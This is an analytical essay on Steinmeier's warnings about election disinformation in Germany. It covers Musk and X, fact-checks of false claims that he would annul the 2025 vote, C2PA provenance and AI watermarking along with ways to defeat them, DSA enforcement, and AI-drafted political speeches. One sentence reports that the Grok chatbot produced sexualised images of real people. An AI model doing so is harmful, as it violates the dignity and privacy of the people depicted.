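A voter in Leipzig might see the Milina Graz video and then a post in which Musk praises the AfD. She knows who Musk is and can ask what he stands to gain, so she can discount his post. The video gives her no such chance, because its makers hid their identity and invented the woman who speaks in it. Covert influence wrongs her by deceiving her, while open influence, if it wrongs her at all, must do so for another reason.

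Free speech protects a good deal of what Musk did. People often comment on foreign elections, including German politicians who have opinions about American candidates. Voters also have an interest in hearing what outsiders think, including people they dislike. Taken literally, Steinmeier's rejection of "all attempts at external influence" would apply even to a French president wishing a German chancellor luck. He presumably did not mean that, but he did not explain how to distinguish acceptable comment from interference.

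The better case against Musk rests on his ownership of X. If X secretly promotes his posts, users can see who is speaking but not why the post reached them. DW reported, without giving figures, that recent studies had found that X's algorithm favoured posts by Musk and right-wing users, and that thousands of illegitimate accounts amplified Musk and the AfD. To measure any such advantage, researchers would have to set up new accounts that behave alike, record what X recommends to them and compare this with what users post and like independently of those recommendations. Otherwise, a feed full of AfD posts might mean only that the party posts more or that its supporters are more active. It is reasonable to suspect an advantage, but its size is unknown without such a comparison.

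Annulment is a harder subject for Steinmeier's side. A foreign post may change a vote, but a court that annuls an election discards every vote, including those of people who never saw the influence campaign. Annulment also gives the leading candidate's supporters a reason to believe that the establishment will not accept defeat. The Romanian judges can be defended on the grounds that a president who takes office through a manipulated vote is difficult to remove, and that letting the result stand would reward the manipulation. But that defence requires strong evidence that the manipulation affected the result, which is the least certain part of the Romanian case. Steinmeier never proposed annulling an election, but he did use Romania as a warning, and the judgment alarmed many people more than the manipulation did.

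His critics also object that a president should not take sides. Steinmeier had already answered this on 13 February 2022, after his re-election, when he promised to be nonpartisan but "not neutral" where democracy is concerned, and said that whoever attacks it would have him as an opponent. But the AfD's supporters do not think they are attacking democracy, and many believe they are using it. When a former Social Democratic politician tells them otherwise three days before an election in which the Social Democrats are competing with the AfD, they have some reason to hear a campaign speech. The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on Gauck gives a president ample room for such remarks, so this is more a question of prudence than of law. In December, when he criticised a platform and asked for decency, Steinmeier stayed further from the contest than he did in Gütersloh.

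### The effect on the result

The AfD finished second on 23 February with 20.8 per cent of the vote, about twice its share in 2021. Polls had already put it in second place in December, before most of Musk's campaigning, so he can hardly have caused most of the increase. His millions of views came from all over the world. German elections are still not won or lost online, according to an Otto Brenner Foundation study cited in *Far Right, Russia, TikTok*, a Die Zeit column published in English by Worldcrunch. The columnist doubts that this will last. In seven weeks of summer 2024, the 25 most popular TikTok accounts of right-wing populists and extremists published nearly 600 videos, which drew almost 10 million views.

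Even a small effect on the vote could have changed which parties governed. The BSW missed the five per cent threshold for entering the Bundestag by fewer than 10,000 votes. Had it cleared the threshold, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would not have had a majority together. Nothing here shows that fakes or foreign posts kept the BSW below the threshold, or that they helped it.

### The false claim that Steinmeier would annul the election

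In early January 2025, disinformation posts distorted Steinmeier's warning, claiming that he had threatened to annul the election if the wrong party won. A Dutch version said he would do so if left-wing parties lost and millions of Germans voted for the AfD. The German news agency dpa had rejected both versions by 9 January, according to the fact-check database CIMPLE Explorer (2025).

The claim drew its credibility from Steinmeier's speech of 27 December. GADMO's *Facts against Fakes*, a newsletter from a network of German and Austrian fact-checkers, found no evidence that he had said anything of the kind. An article linked as proof reported only his warning against foreign influence. The invention probably seemed plausible because he had used the same speech to dissolve parliament and to mention Romania's election, which a court had just annulled. Someone who half remembered the news could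 easily combine the two. An anonymous user's note in the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025), which preserves comments that X users attach to posts, traced the claim to a "satire" site, but the note does not prove that the claim began there.

On 9 January Breton told a French broadcaster that Europe had enforced its laws in Romania and would have to do so in Germany if necessary. He was talking about the Digital Services Act. An account on X presented this as an admission that the EU had annulled the Romanian election and might do the same in Germany. Musk shared the account's post two days later, calling Breton a bully, and his own post received over 21 million views, DW found. Breton replied that the EU has no mechanism to nullify an election anywhere.

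The claim about Steinmeier kept circulating after it was refuted. On 21 February the Niedersächsischer Landeswahlleiter's *Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), a press release from the official in charge of elections in Lower Saxony, corrected it again, along with rumours about the ballot papers. Every ballot had a hole or a missing corner at the top right so that blind voters could line it up with a stencil, but one rumour held that this made a ballot invalid. On election night a new version of the Steinmeier claim circulated, in which he had reacted to the preliminary result by threatening to annul the AfD's share of the vote. CIMPLE Explorer records that dpa rejected that as well.

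The federal president has no part in deciding whether an election is valid. Anyone entitled to vote can lodge an objection. A Bundestag committee examines it and makes a recommendation, and the Bundestag then decides under Article 41 of the Basic Law. Voters and parties can challenge the decision before the Federal Constitutional Court. The Bundestag or the court can declare an election wholly or partly invalid, but only for serious errors. In *Bundestagswahl Berlin* (2023), its ruling on the 2021 Bundestag election in Berlin, the court held that a partial rerun takes precedence over annulling the whole vote, because a court must interfere as little as possible.

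The 2025 election drew 1,041 objections, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sechste Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2026). One came from the BSW, which wanted a recount, and in December 2025 the committee recommended that the Bundestag reject it. The procedure has a weakness, since members of parliament judge the election that gave them their seats, and some would have lost those seats if a recount had gone in the BSW's favour. The right to take the case to the Federal Constitutional Court is a safeguard against this conflict of interest.

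## What Steinmeier asks of citizens, media, platforms and politicians

When Steinmeier opened the Forum Bellevue discussion in July 2024, he quoted his guest Maria Ressa's advice that education matters most in the long run and laws in the medium run, but that for now people have to work together. His own requests in that speech, *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (Steinmeier, 2024), mostly concern the same things. He has since become more insistent about platforms, and in 2026 his office added a request to politicians who let AI write for them.

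### Citizens

Steinmeier told his guests that media education is also education for democracy. He wants people to be able to use verifiable facts to question sources. This could mean a habit as simple as checking how old a website is, as readers of the fake Habeck story could have done.

Teaching source-checking in schools changes the electorate slowly, because a child who started school in the year of the speech will first vote in a Bundestag election in about 2036. The states run the schools, so neither the president nor the federal government can require them to teach it.

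Steinmeier is the patron of Jugend debattiert, a school debating competition that reaches about 200,000 young people at more than 1,500 schools each year. The organisers draw lots to decide which side each pupil argues, so pupils have to think through both. In his speech at the 2026 final, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier beim Bundesfinale 2026* (Steinmeier, 2026), he cited the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that a conversation succeeds only if each side assumes the other might be right. The competition is good training in weighing arguments, but it does not teach pupils to recognise deepfakes such as cloned voices.

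Media education also leaves most of the checking to the people being deceived. Checking a fake takes longer than making one, and hardly anyone will check every post. Media education can even backfire if it is taught badly, because people who learn mainly that any picture might be fake may stop believing real ones. Steinmeier's emphasis on verifiable facts partly guards against that, and he also asked for better protection against misuse.

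He also wants citizens to speak up. On 9 November 2025, the anniversary of the 1918 revolution, the 1938 pogroms and the fall of the Berlin Wall, he urged people who stay silent to get involved in parliament, at football, at school, at the bus stop and at work. *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier bei einer Matinee zum 9. November* (Steinmeier, 2025) is mostly about extremism, so he was asking people to contradict extremists rather than correct fakes. In June 2026 he told the young debaters to join in "above all" in group chats. That is sensible advice, since a relative can answer a false story about ballot papers in a family chat that fact-checkers cannot see.

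Speaking up can be risky, as Steinmeier acknowledged in November when he described volunteers who are spat on and democracy projects that have to hide their addresses. It can also backfire, and in the same speech he warned the centre-left against dismissing every unwelcome remark as far-right, because that would leave subjects such as migration to the extremists.

### Journalism and a European media platform

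In July 2024 Steinmeier said that AI makes independent, professional journalism even more important. The coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD that took office in 2025 has offered the press little money. According to Hartung, in *Medienvielfalt stärken und Meinungsfreiheit sichern*, the parties' media negotiators had agreed to cut value added tax on newspapers and magazines to zero, which would cost about 700 million euros a year, but the final coalition agreement left this out. The parties did say that journalism should be able to count as a non-profit activity, and that they would examine a levy on online platforms that use media content.

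Public money for the press raises the worry that newspapers will be less critical of the government that funds them. A tax cut raises this worry less than a grant does, because every publisher gets the cut regardless of what it prints.

Steinmeier also mentioned proposals for a common European media platform that would make Europeans less dependent on American or Chinese algorithms. It would be organised under public law, like Germany's public broadcasters, so neither a company nor the government would own it. He left it to his guests to judge whether this was realistic and said the idea was already more than ten years old. The coalition agreement supports building such a platform with the involvement of ARTE, the Franco-German broadcaster, Hartung reports, but this political commitment is still a long way from a service that people use.

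A European platform would have difficulty attracting an audience. People go to YouTube because nearly everything is there, and those who distrust public broadcasters are unlikely to leave it for another public broadcaster. The platform would also need an algorithm to decide what to show first. Its managers could publish the rules and not reward outrage, but they would still be choosing what to promote, and critics would accuse them of political bias.

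### How a provenance label works

Steinmeier's most technical request was for "something like" a provenance label for information, though he did not describe how it should work. A provenance label shows where something comes from, such as a camera, a newsroom or an AI system. A year earlier he had suggested a visible watermark on AI output, which would identify only artificial material.

The best-known provenance standard, C2PA, uses signed metadata. When a photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the file. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, and signs them with a secret digital key. A certificate shows whose key it is. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody has altered the image, the two hashes no longer match. Editing software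 that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so a reader can see, for example, that a newsroom cropped the picture. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built the system into some cameras, and Adobe and OpenAI attach such records to AI images.

A signature would be most useful against fakes like the Matryoshka videos, which depend on stolen logos, because a forger can copy the Tagesschau logo but not the broadcaster's signing key. But signatures only help if viewers expect them and notice when they are missing, and most authentic pictures currently have none. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata that contains the signature, and many platforms also remove it when they process an upload.

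A valid signature also does not prove that what a picture shows is true. The staged video of election workers destroying AfD ballots in Saxony-Anhalt could have carried one, since a real camera filmed real people. The signature would have shown which device recorded the scene, but not that the workers were actors.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the generator slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that a detector can find but people cannot see. One method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each new word and nudges the model towards one of them. A person writing 200 words without the key would use about 100 words from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain 130 or more. In a 20-word post, 13 favoured words are the same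 proportion but prove almost nothing, since about one in eight unmarked posts would contain at least that many.

Paraphrasing a text pushes the count back towards chance, and heavy editing can damage the pattern in an image. A forger can also use a freely available model and switch the watermark off. Adding a watermark to a genuine image may be worse for elections. Someone could run a real, embarrassing photograph of a politician through an AI editor to add a watermark, then present the mark as proof that the photograph is fake.

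The AI Act's labelling duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that year kept them but gave companies with generators already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable mark. Companies that obey the rules will label a great deal of harmless material, but the people who made the Habeck video would have ignored the law. For elections, Steinmeier's idea of marking genuine material is therefore more promising.

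### Platforms

In Munich in February 2025, Steinmeier demanded that TikTok, X and other technology companies comply with EU law like everyone else. He said Europe would not allow platforms to destroy its democratic societies or seriously harm its children. The European Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act by fining a very large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

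The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, 120 million euros, two years later. It found that X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. X challenged the fine in court in February 2026. The finding on data access matters most for Steinmeier's warning about X, because access affects how well outsiders can measure any bias in the feed.

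None of these breaches was about the algorithm itself. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to the systems that recommend posts on X, and opened another into Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The slow pace is a serious weakness. A careful procedure protects companies from arbitrary penalties, but it can end too late to protect an election. The first fine came more than nine months after the Bundestag election.

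In the only passage about the internet in his November 2025 speech, Steinmeier said everyone had long known that algorithms promote outrage and stir up fear and anger. "What are we actually waiting for?" he asked, and called for effective rules and for intelligent tools that bring people together. Years earlier, when X was still Twitter, he had explained in a speech published by the German government that platforms live on advertising, so their algorithms select whatever keeps people at the screen longest and brings in the most revenue, and that nothing seems to hold attention as well as indignation and fear.

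This account of the companies' incentives is convincing. In November, though, he went further and said that algorithms radicalise people and tempt them to violence. He cited no study, and the research on political posts does not support such a sweeping claim.

He did not spell out the rules he wanted. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on a profile of the user. Few people benefit if they have to look for it, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. X already has one tool of the kind he described. A user's note appears under a misleading post only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. On the most divisive claims, such agreement may come late or not at all.

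Steinmeier asked that the debate about protecting young people from social media not take too long or come to nothing. The federal government had appointed an expert commission two months earlier and wanted its recommendations in 2026. In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from having accounts on the main platforms. An age limit requires checking everyone's age, including adults', which reduces privacy. A limit like Australia's would also mean that Germans, who can vote for the European Parliament at 16, first encounter political content on social media around the time they first vote.

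### Who decides what is false

Any rule against falsehood needs someone to decide what is false, and that person may be wrong or have an interest in the answer. In Germany, this objection led to a public dispute over the 2025 coalition agreement. The parties wrote that freedom of opinion does not cover deliberately spreading false factual claims. They wanted the media regulators, which are independent of the government, to be able to act against "information manipulation", hate and incitement on the basis of clear laws. They also called for a ban on the mass, coordinated use of bots and fake accounts.

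Critics online spoke of a "ministry of truth". The writers' association PEN Berlin told the parties that anyone who does not want such a ministry should not make a truth law either, and objected to what it understood as a new offence of information manipulation. Hartung thinks the alarm is unnecessary. He reads the passage as mainly giving more powers to the states' existing media authorities. These authorities can already ban a private broadcaster's unlawful programmes, penalise the broadcaster or revoke its licence, but they cannot make a platform delete an obvious falsehood. He quotes the media lawyers Tobias Gostomzyk and Victor Meckenstock, who find hardly any basis in the text for a general ban on lying and say such a ban would not be legally enforceable.

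This is a good answer to the fear of a new ministry, but it does not remove PEN Berlin's concern, because an independent regulator would still have to decide which claims count as disinformation. Sometimes that is easy, as with the story about 1.9 million Kenyans, which was plainly false. But a post claiming that Germany's labour agreement with Kenya will lead to mass immigration is a prediction, and voters are entitled to make even foolish predictions. The regulator would also have to prove intent, which would be hard in a case like Musk's crime chart.

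The proposed ban on fake accounts avoids most of these problems. To enforce it, a regulator has to prove that one operator is posting as hundreds of invented people, but does not have to judge whether the posts are true. The ban would cover covert campaigns like Matryoshka but not Musk, who posts under his own name.

In November 2025, Steinmeier named lies, demagogy, incitement, mockery and hate together as a danger to democracy. Incitement to hatred and public trivialisation of the Holocaust are crimes in Germany, as he pointed out, while mockery and most political lies are legal. He has not proposed that anyone should rule on the truth, but his call to enforce "democratic rules" online would reassure more of his critics if he had said which of these kinds of speech he wanted to restrict.

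### Politicians and AI-written speeches

In June 2026 German newspapers discussed a different use of AI. Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, had apparently let AI write speeches for him, and Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs, faced similar reports. Pausch (2026) argued in *Wem Worte egal sind, der sollte kein Politiker werden* that politicians who do this deprive themselves of their most important resource. Speechwriters for leading politicians told Markwardt (2026), for *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik*, that AI had long been helping with the writing.

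*Steinmeier warnt vor KI-Missbrauch in der Politik* (2026) reports that Der Spiegel obtained a statement from Steinmeier's office. Elected politicians should never be tempted to delegate their judgement to automated text generation, the office said, as quoted in osna.fm's *German President Warns Against Political Misuse of AI*. It also said that every political speech or text must be attributable to a human being. The office added that Steinmeier does not use AI for his speeches, and that his staff may use it for research but not to draft any part of a speech or greeting.

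An AI-written speech is neither disinformation nor a deepfake. Voters hear what the politician really said, though they may be wrong about who thought of it. It matters for elections because of accountability. If a candidate makes a promise she has barely read, voters cannot learn much from it about what she will do.

Steinmeier's objection to delegating judgement is more convincing than his office's strict rule against AI drafting. Politicians have always read out other people's words, and Steinmeier's own staff prepare drafts for him. A human speechwriter can at least explain why a sentence is there and warn that it contradicts last year's speech. But a minister who takes an AI draft apart and rewrites it has used more judgement than one who reads a ghostwriter's text unchanged.

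Four days before the news of the statement, Steinmeier had made the better argument, without mentioning AI, at a memorial for the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He said in *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier bei einer Gedenkstunde für Jürgen Habermas* (Steinmeier, 2026) that public debate depends on people meeting one another in an honest search for truth, and that this applied directly to him as a political speaker. That standard also applies to dishonest speeches written without AI.

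Steinmeier's rule binds only his own office. The AI Act will rarely force other politicians to disclose AI drafting. It requires AI-written texts on public affairs to be labelled, but exempts those that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, an exemption most ministers' offices could claim.

At the German Unity Day ceremony in Bremen on 3 October 2026, Steinmeier complained of shrill emotion on social media and of confusion over whether a human or a machine is writing, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Steinmeier warnt*. He linked online lies and manipulation to the growing strength of extremists and referred to the AfD's recent election successes. Deutschlandfunk's *Steinmeier kritisiert "politische Demagogie extremistischer Kräfte"* (2026) also reported his warning that online lies threaten freedom and unity. He insisted that every vote counts and deserves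 to be taken seriously, but said that a quarter of voters or more were turning away from basic decisions of the republic. Online deception was only part of his explanation, which also included a distrust of the political order that he described as widespread.

A month later, Steinmeier argued that Europe must catch up with the United States and China in AI if it wants a say in how the technology is regulated (dpa-AFX, *Steinmeier*, 2026). He called AI the "technology question of the 21st century" and warned of its possible consequences for democratic societies (*Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts*, 2026). In Munich he had already supported large investments in European AI and digital independence.

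The argument is only partly right for the laws that protect elections. X has to obey the Digital Services Act because it has users in the EU, whether or not Europe has a rival to Grok. European technology would matter more for the Commission's enforcement of the law, because governments that rely on American companies for AI have more to lose from a dispute with the US government over a fine.
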